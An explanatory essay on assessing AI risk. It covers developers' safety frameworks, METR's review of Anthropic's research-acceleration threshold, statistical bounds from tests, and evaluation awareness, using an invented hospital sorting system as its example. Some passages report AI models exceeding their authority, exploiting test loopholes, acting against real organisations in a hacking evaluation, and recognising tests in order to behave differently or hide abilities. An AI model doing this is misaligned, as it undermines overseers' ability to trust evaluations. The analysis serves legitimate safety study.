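People who write a safety case may also start from the belief that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed serious hazards and had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A reviewer whose job is to look for ways the system could be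 unsafe is some protection against this.

### Who decides

At the hospital, the manager who chose the sorter might also be the person who approves it. That manager would have a reason to approve it, because rejecting it would mean explaining a cancelled contract, while patients who wait too long may never learn why. It would be better for the medical director to decide, after hearing from someone who represents patients, and to sign a record of the risks the hospital has accepted. The manager can still argue for going ahead.

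AI companies have a larger conflict of interest than outside reviewers because they can lose customers and investment if a release is delayed. But outside reviewers, as Kim and colleagues point out, may lack access to important information. Companies can reduce both problems by giving outsiders more access and some insiders real independence from the product team.

Few companies promise either kind of independence in detail. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 developers 0% for involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Many frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Phrases such as "may consider" also leave even major steps, such as a pause, optional.

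### How developers' frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The highest score on each criterion shows what is already possible.

| Area | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
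|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by adopting only commitments that a competitor has already made. Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because other industries have long had internal auditors and risk officers that AI companies can copy. Estimating the risk of a new kind of model is a harder scientific problem, and even the best practices for doing so score only 39%.

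The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Unless companies list their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a lower standard.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their safety, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers gave credit for making a commitment without judging how good it was. The scoring also required judgement, though they published their reasons for all 780 scores. Low scores are unsurprising in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Low scores still matter where the law holds developers to their own frameworks, as in California, because a developer can comply with a vague commitment without doing much.

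### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. This wording took effect in July 2026. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

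METR had access to a private version of that report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

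The measurement is too uncertain to conclude confidently that the threshold has not been crossed. Most of METR's team concluded that by October, Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Under the same rule, it would have treated the threshold at issue here as crossed in August.

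Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since a technique that speeds up research could make the race between developers more dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. One solution would be to show the evidence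 to a government body that has no competing product and must keep it secret.

The terms of a review affect how much readers can rely on it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review of another section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if developers can veto reviews, readers may see only the favourable ones. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, could have requested its own outside review of the August report but did not.

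### Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped such unilateral commitments.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The revised policy adds that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Cheng points out that the roadmap has no goal for alignment, the work of making models reliably do what their developers intend.

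Critics reply that a company most needs a commitment to pause when stopping would hurt it most, which is when rivals are close behind. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while trying to build it first. Before the policy changed, Stelling and colleagues had raised the wider problem that developers who measure their risks against each other can all lower their standards together.

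A pause could still prevent harm from Anthropic's own models, even if Anthropic is right that it might do little to slow other companies. Every other developer in the race could also make Anthropic's argument. The change also makes Anthropic harder to hold to account. Outsiders could check whether the company had kept a promise to stop at a stated level of risk, but now Anthropic judges both how dangerous its models are and whether its competitors' behaviour justifies continuing.

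## Why thorough assessment leaves unknown risks

Every decision to deploy a system relies on an estimate of the remaining risk, and that estimate leaves out any hazard the assessors did not list. Some hazards stay off the list because they are too rare to appear in tests. Others arise only after deployment, when people use the system in new ways. With very capable models, test results also depend on the test's setup and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

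### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer retrains the sorter on more of the hospital's patient messages, and the new version sorts all 300 urgent test messages correctly. The hospital can't conclude that the sorter never misses an urgent message, but it can work out how high the true error rate might still be.

If the sorter misses a share *p* of urgent messages, it gets any one message right with probability 1 − p. It gets *n* independent messages right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

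1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3.
4. Divide by n, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This figure is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For 300 messages it is 1%, because a sorter that missed 1% or more would pass all 300 at most about 5% of the time. An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 20 misses a year.

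The bound applies only to messages like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 came from patients writing in a second language, the bound for that group is about 10%. If testers wrote 100 messages and then made two reworded copies of each, the 300 results are not independent, so the true bound is closer to 3%. If the developer had already used the same 300 messages to correct the sorter, a clean result would prove very little.

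Tighter bounds quickly require many more messages. To find 300 urgent messages, someone would have to read about 30,000, or eight weeks' worth. A bound of 0.1% would require 3,000 urgent messages, which would take a year and a half to arrive.

The same rule applies to any report of zero failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in 2026, describes a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. How much risk the 0% result rules out depends on the number of trials. No failures in 100 trials would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%, and no failures in 10,000 with a rate as high as 0.03%.

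### Rare behaviour at large scale

A failure too rare to show up in tests can still happen many times when a system has many users. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million uses, on average. In 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or 9.5%.

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
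| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

If a model behaves harmfully in one of every million uses, a developer that runs 100,000 tests will probably not see the behaviour. If people then use the model a billion times a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times a day.

Developers can automate three million tests, but they still have to recognise harmful behaviour when it appears. For example, the score in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking evaluation did not show that some agents had acted against real organisations.

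### Older results from safety-critical software

Engineers encountered these limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that limit, the system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

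Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the same level of reliability takes only 16 days. This exception can also apply to AI systems. At that speed, a computer could run a year of the hospital's messages through the sorter in under six hours. But testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

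Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no information about the system, they derived the following formula:

*chance of surviving a further period t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

A system that has run for time t₀ without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ without failing. If the hospital counts urgent messages instead of hours, a sorter that has handled 300 correctly has a 50% chance of getting the next 300 right. Its chance of handling a year's 2,000 urgent messages without a miss is 300 ÷ 2,300, or 13%.

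Fixing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers had to increase the total testing time almost twelvefold to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

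Observers can gain more confidence if they have other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual kinds add little for software:

- *A good record with earlier products.* If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at 11/12. This leaves an 8% chance of failure, even if the new product closely resembles the old ones.
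- *A mathematical proof.* It applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality.
- *A test under extreme conditions.* A bridge that holds twice the expected load will probably hold the normal one. Software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because unusual combinations of events cause its failures.

The record of earlier products matters for AI because developers often cite experience with previous models as evidence that a new one is safe. But each new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, so the 8% in this example is probably too optimistic.

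These results matter most when a single failure would be a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately reliable surgical robot could still reduce risk, because human surgeons also make mistakes. Similarly, the hospital's old system caused six serious harms a year, so the hospital doesn't need to prove that the sorter fails less than once in a billion messages.

### Estimating failure types not yet seen

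The rule of three gives a bound on how often a system fails. A developer may also want to know how many of its future failures will be of a kind it has never seen. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple answer:

*chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of failures recorded*

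Suppose several hospitals use the same AI system to sort patients, and doctors group the 500 failures they record by cause. Some causes, such as patients describing a heart attack as indigestion, appear dozens of times, but 25 appear only once. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 25 ÷ 500, or 5%.

This works because we can treat a randomly chosen record from the 500 as the latest to arrive. It would have been a surprise only if no other record shared its cause. This is true of 25 records, so a new record should be a surprise about 5% of the time.

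The estimate helps a team decide when to stop searching. If the hospitals record another 500 failures and only ten causes appear exactly once in all 1,000 records, the estimated chance that the next failure has a new cause falls to 1%. More searching of the same kind would then find few new causes.

The estimate doesn't show how severe the unseen failures will be or how many causes make up the 5%. It also depends on how finely the doctors divide the causes, because fewer causes appear only once when the categories are broad. It holds only if future failures arise in the same conditions as past ones and staff notice them. If patients never learn that the sorter delayed their messages, those failures are missing from the 500.

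A related method compares the lists of two independent teams to estimate how many risks both missed. In the London warfarin study by Potts and colleagues, the teams listed 72 and 61 risks, with at most 30 in common. If the second team found 30 of the first team's 72 risks, it found about 42% of them. If its 61 risks are also about 42% of all the risks, there are about 146 in total. The two lists together contain 103 different risks, which would leave about 43 that neither team found.

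The true number could be higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious risks, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. It could also be lower if the teams described some of the same risks in different words and the researchers did not match them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers can get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, used this idea to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. Their method has four steps:

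1. Choose a harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and write several hundred requests that might produce it.
2. For each request, measure the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. If it refuses 999 times in 1,000, a single try will probably look safe, but the probability is 0.1%.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and fit a trend that shows how the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows.
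4. Extend the trend to the number of requests expected in real use.

The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, predicts this pattern under fairly general conditions.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The researchers also found that an attacker who tried enough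 requests could have a high chance of success even when no single request worked reliably.

The forecasts are useful but imprecise. If a developer expects a behaviour 100 times a day and the forecast is off by a factor of ten, the true number could be 10 or 1,000. The researchers checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses extends the trend a million-fold. The result also depends heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest.

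The method assumes that real requests come from the same mix as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or users who find new purposes for the model. The method also can't forecast harms that nobody has thought of, because someone has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability.

### Changes after the test

All these calculations treat the test as a sample of real use. But testers can sample only the conditions that exist when they run the test, and these can change after deployment.

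Suppose that a year after launch, many of the hospital's patients use their own AI assistants to write their messages. The assistants write calm, well-organised paragraphs, but the sorter has learned to recognise urgency partly from short, anxious messages. It still misses 1% of the urgent messages that patients write themselves, and it misses 10% of those written by assistants. If assistants write 30% of urgent messages, the number missed rises from 20 a year to 74, although nobody has changed the sorter.

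The assistants could also cause the opposite problem by describing every complaint as serious to get their users a quick answer. If this moved 10% of routine messages into the urgent pile, nurses would have about 55 more messages a day to read there, on top of the five or six that are truly urgent. Each assistant would be doing what its user wants, but together they would make the urgent pile much less useful.

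Other changes can make test results out of date in similar ways:

- *New users and uses.* A children's clinic in the same hospital starts using the sorter because it already has a licence. The tests covered only adults.
- *Added tools.* Managers let the sorter send automatic replies. A mistake that used to delay an answer can now give a patient false reassurance. Stelling and colleagues note that better supporting software and new methods of attack can make stronger protection necessary even if the model's own abilities stay the same.
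- *Updates.* The developer corrects a fault in the sorter and accidentally creates another. The 300 clean results apply to the old version, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability.

Some harms arise only when many organisations deploy similar systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of how AI might cause a global catastrophe, points out that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same models. If one hospital's patient-sorting system fails, nearby hospitals can take some of its patients. If 50 hospitals use the same model and an update makes it misread chest pain, all 50 have the problem on the same day. Each hospital could have assessed its own system carefully and found the risk acceptable.

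Slow social effects are also hard to test. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually lose meaningful control as institutions delegate more decisions to AI, though they don't estimate how likely this is. On a smaller scale, nurses who work from a sorted list for five years may become worse at spotting urgent messages themselves, which a test lasting a few weeks can't measure. The hospital would then find it harder to stop using the sorter, even if it discovered a serious fault.

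### Different kinds of ignorance

People often respond to uncertainty by asking for more tests, but this helps only with some of the things that assessors don't know.

| What the assessors lack | Example at the hospital | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Enough trials | They have tested only 300 urgent messages | More messages of the same kind |
| A realistic test | Staff invented test messages with clear symptoms | Messages from real patients |
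| Knowledge that other people have | Nurses know that patients often mention the worst symptom last | Asking the nurses |
| Facts about the future | Nobody knows how patients' AI assistants will write next year | Watching for changes and testing again |
| The idea of the hazard | Nobody has thought of it | A wider search, and limits that work against any hazard |

An assessor can list a hazard and still know too little about it. For example, the hospital might foresee in January that patients will use AI assistants, and it might generate some sample messages to test. Its estimate of the risk would be rough because the real assistants don't exist yet, but someone would know to watch for the problem. If nobody thinks of the assistants, the hospital may notice only that misses have risen and spend months looking for a fault in the sorter.

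### How the set-up changes a model's score

Developers also have to find out what a model could do with the best tools and prompts. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

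ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives scores for both set-ups at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the same model solved less than a fifth of the test in one set-up and almost all of it in the other. The gap is smaller but still substantial for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a November 2026 score of 100%, which the model achieved in the adapted set-up. It scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

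The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored only 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

Both arguments are sound. A common set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, but the highest score is more relevant to a capability threshold, because developers need to know what a determined user could achieve. If a hacking test showed the same pattern as ARC-AGI-3, and stronger safeguards were required for scores above 80%, a developer that used only the standard set-up would release GPT-6.2 Astra without those safeguards.

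Even the highest score shows only the minimum a model can do, and a better set-up may not be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the adapted set-up cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run in the standard one.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. It could follow rules more carefully, deliberately hide an ability, or behave worse than usual because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result, and also because models now exploit loopholes in tests more often.

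Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute on *EvalDetectBench*, which measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked the models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the interaction served a real need or seemed designed to probe the model's behaviour.

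The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that, given one random test and one random real conversation, it has an 89% chance of rating the test as more test-like. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best. Stronger models have come out since, so current scores are probably higher.

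These scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show that a model considers whether a conversation is real during an ordinary test, or that it would act differently if it did. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The records also contained misleading clues. All the models were more likely to judge a conversation real if a Claude model had written the replies, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores.

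A model can also distinguish tests from real use internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models. In every model, a simple measurement of this activity distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs contained no sign that the model had detected a test. Developers who only search a model's written reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" could therefore miss most cases.

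The internal measurement may partly reflect style, since test questions and casual conversations differ in many ways. To check whether the measured activity affects what models write, Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed it towards the "test" side in four models. The models then mentioned being tested more often, which suggests that it does. However, the measurement could not predict which particular answers would mention a test.

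The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 openly available models. When they presented requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. On a set of harmful requests, framing had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, and in some cases models complied up to 30 points more often. A model's ability to detect tests was only weakly related to most of the other measures, so a high detection score doesn't show that its safety results are wrong.

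A large number of passed tests can still be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises 90% of them. If it passes 1,000 tests, only about 100 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, instead of the 0.3% it would give if all 1,000 tests counted. Testers don't know which 100 count, and they can't find out by running more tests of the same kind.

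In one case that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside evaluator declined to formally assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. The decision was reasonable, but it creates an awkward incentive, because a model that recognised tests just as often but never said so would have been assessed.

Testers can make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and letting the new model write its own, as researchers at OpenAI proposed. Li and colleagues found that this did not remove the clues left by the original writer, even when they replaced up to nine messages. They recommend comparing tests with real conversations from the same family of models and reporting, alongside each test's safety results, how easily a model can recognise it as a test.

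### How far developers can narrow unknown risk

Assessors arguably don't need to identify every hazard. They can search widely, leave a safety margin and limit how people use the system, and each measure helps with a different part of the problem.

*Wide search* has the most room for improvement because many developers have barely begun it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies they studied scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies' safety frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Open-ended red teaming, a second team with a different background, and interviews with users would find hazards outside these categories. But even a wide search can find only hazards that already exist or that somebody can imagine.

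*Safety margins* work when an ability can be measured on a scale. A developer that requires stronger safeguards at 80% on a hacking test could apply them from 60% instead, in case the test missed some of the model's ability. Stelling and colleagues support such margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. But a 20-point margin would have been too small for GPT-6 Astra. Changing the set-up raised its score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. A margin on a hacking test also doesn't protect against hazards unrelated to hacking.

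*Limits on use* can protect people even from a hazard that nobody has listed. For example, the hospital's limits on what the sorter may do still apply, whatever fault it turns out to have. Limits also keep real use closer to the test conditions. The hospital tested its sorter on messages from adults, so the 1% bound is more likely to hold in real use if the software sends messages about children straight to a nurse. Limiting a model to ten million uses a day instead of a billion also reduces how often a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs, from 1,000 times a day to ten.

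Restrictions that guard against unknown hazards are harder to justify than others, because the developer can't point to a specific danger that outweighs the lost benefits. Refusing to deploy a system also carries unknown risk, since the method it would replace may have hidden faults.

How much unknown risk is acceptable therefore depends partly on whether people can recover from a surprise. If the sorter starts to fail in a new way, the hospital can switch it off, though some patients may already have suffered serious harm. If a developer's model helps someone release a dangerous virus, switching off the model won't stop the virus.

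## How well past assessments predicted harm and changed what was deployed

An organisation can complete an impact assessment and still get its predictions wrong, or predict a harm correctly and deploy the system anyway. Judging how well assessments work therefore requires checking whether organisations do them, whether the predictions come true, and whether the work changes the system or prevents harm. Researchers have counted assessments fairly often and have checked the predictions in environmental ones, but there is very little evidence on whether AI assessments reduce harm.

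### How many organisations complete their assessments

Since April 2019, Canada's federal departments have had to publish an assessment before launching an automated decision system. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 assessments published by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. An earlier article in The Conversation, a news site written by academics, counted 18.

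*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found public assessments for only about 12 (4%) of 303 automated tools used by Canadian governments. Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires assessments only for systems in production that help make decisions about clients. A translation tool for staff, for example, does not need one. Calculating a compliance rate would first require a count of the systems that do.

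In November 2025 Canada published a register of its federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found few completed assessments. Many of the systems are probably exempt from assessment, since 86% are for government employees and 44% are still in development. But a tool that only staff use can still affect the public. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data to give officers ranked matches and security flags, and its entry gives almost no detail on how officers check these results.

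The count also depends on what a department chooses to call AI. Immigration officers use a tool called Chinook to summarise visa applications, but it does not appear in the register under that name. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the immigration department considers Chinook a spreadsheet tool that makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers worry that officers sometimes rely on its summaries instead of reading the full application.

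New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

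An employer that hasn't published an audit isn't necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

A December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller suggests that exemptions are only part of the explanation. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, perhaps because few applicants know when software has rejected them. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% did not reach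 the right place.

Organisations can do many assessments if they commit staff to the work. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* describes 107 that Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out with practitioners at one large online company, on systems for recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions. That is almost five times as many as all of Canada's federal departments combined had published by August 2024.

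### How accurate the predictions are

No study seems to have compared the predictions in a large set of AI impact assessments with what happened. Researchers have done this for environmental impact statements, on which AI assessments are modelled.

| Audit | What it covered | Which predictions were testable | How accurate they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisset (1984) | Four large British developments | 77 of 791 | 57 of the 77 were probably accurate |
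| Culhane (1987) | 239 forecasts from 29 American statements | Most forecasts gave no number | Fewer than a third were clearly close to the outcome, but few were plainly wrong |
| Buckley (1991) | Up to 1,000 Australian statements | About 3% of statements had testable predictions and the data to check them | 44% on average |

Vague forecasts explain both of Culhane's results, even though the two seem to conflict. Almost any outcome fits a forecast of "some temporary loss of habitat", so the forecast is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A forecast that the project will destroy 40 hectares of marsh can be proved wrong, which also makes it more useful to the person deciding whether to approve the project.

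Buckley's 44% is the average accuracy of the statements' numerical predictions, not the share that came true. Buckley scored each prediction by how closely it matched the measured impact, with 100% for a perfect match. Predictions averaged 53% when the impact was as bad as expected or milder, but only 33% when it was worse, so the statements were least accurate in the cases that mattered most.

The projects with enough data to check may also differ from the rest. A company that measures its pollution for years probably manages it better than one that stops measuring. If so, the true record is worse than these figures suggest. Missing documents add to the problem. A 2025 study of 266 impact assessments for 227 mining projects, cited by the Canadian policy institute IRPP, found that public records were incomplete or missing for 20% of the projects.

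Part of this applies to AI. A rating from Canada's questionnaire, such as "moderate impact" (level II), is even harder to check than a vague forecast about habitat. Someone could show that a department answered a question incorrectly, but no later event can prove that the rating was a wrong prediction.

Predictions about AI are probably less accurate than environmental ones, because AI systems get updates and people change their behaviour around them. Engineers can predict noise from a road with well-tested models, and the road doesn't change after it opens. But predictions about AI can be much easier to check. A mining company may need years of river samples, while a hospital's message-sorting software already records every message and how it was sorted.

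The hospital in the invented example could test a prediction about missed urgent messages better than one about serious harms, which are too rare for a single year's count to be informative. Suppose it predicts that its new system will cause 2.5 serious harms a year, compared with six under the old one. By chance, a system that averages 2.5 could easily cause anywhere from none to six in a particular year, and one that averages six could cause anywhere from two to eleven, so a year with four would fit both. But if staff look for every missed urgent message, a year's count will clearly distinguish a system that misses 50 from one that misses 100.

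An assessment can also fail by leaving out a kind of harm. Das, Tamura and colleagues compared applicants' discussions on Reddit with the Canadian government's assessment of a system that sorts visa applications, and with an outside expert review of it. For applicants, waiting was a serious harm, because delay and uncertainty disrupted their plans and their families' lives. The official assessment did not adequately cover this harm. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and they can't tell whether the sorting system or something else caused a delay. But the system helps decide how officials prioritise applications, so its assessors had good reason to examine waiting times closely.

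An accurate assessment may appear wrong if the safety measures it led to reduced the harm. If a hospital predicts ten serious harms, adds a second check and then records two, the original forecast did not fail. An auditor has to compare the outcome with the estimate of residual risk, meaning the harm expected with the check in place, and find out whether staff carried out the check. If they did not, the auditor should compare the outcome with the original forecast of ten.

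### Whether assessments change systems or reduce harm

There is little evidence on whether impact assessments reduce harm, and no published study appears to have compared the harm from similar AI systems with and without one. Such a study would be difficult because organisations that assess carefully probably also hire better engineers and act faster on complaints. The most severe harms are also too rare to compare in a study of only a few dozen systems.

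*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) provides early evidence on how completing an assessment affects people. The researchers divided 38 university students into teams of three or four, and each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. The imagined product was a realistic video chatbot, either for general use or for screening job applicants. In one 80-minute class, each team worked through an assessment form from Microsoft, the Canadian government or a council of US federal officials.

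| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average concern about generative AI, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Average excitement about it, out of 5 | 4.11 | 3.94 |

Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Some listed effects that no student had named before, including job losses, and more students suggested ways to reduce a harm instead of only naming it.

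The wording of the forms seems to have influenced what the students noticed. Five students newly listed stereotyping as a top concern, all of whom had used Microsoft's form. Only the US form included a question about children, and several of its users became concerned about them. Form designers may therefore be able to draw attention to particular hazards, but a hazard missing from the form may get less attention.

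Johnson and Heidari's study is weak evidence that assessments reduce harm. The students had no real product to change, and nobody followed up with them afterward. The researchers did not test their results for statistical significance. Every student completed a form, so the form's effect can't be separated from the effect of discussing the product with classmates for an hour.

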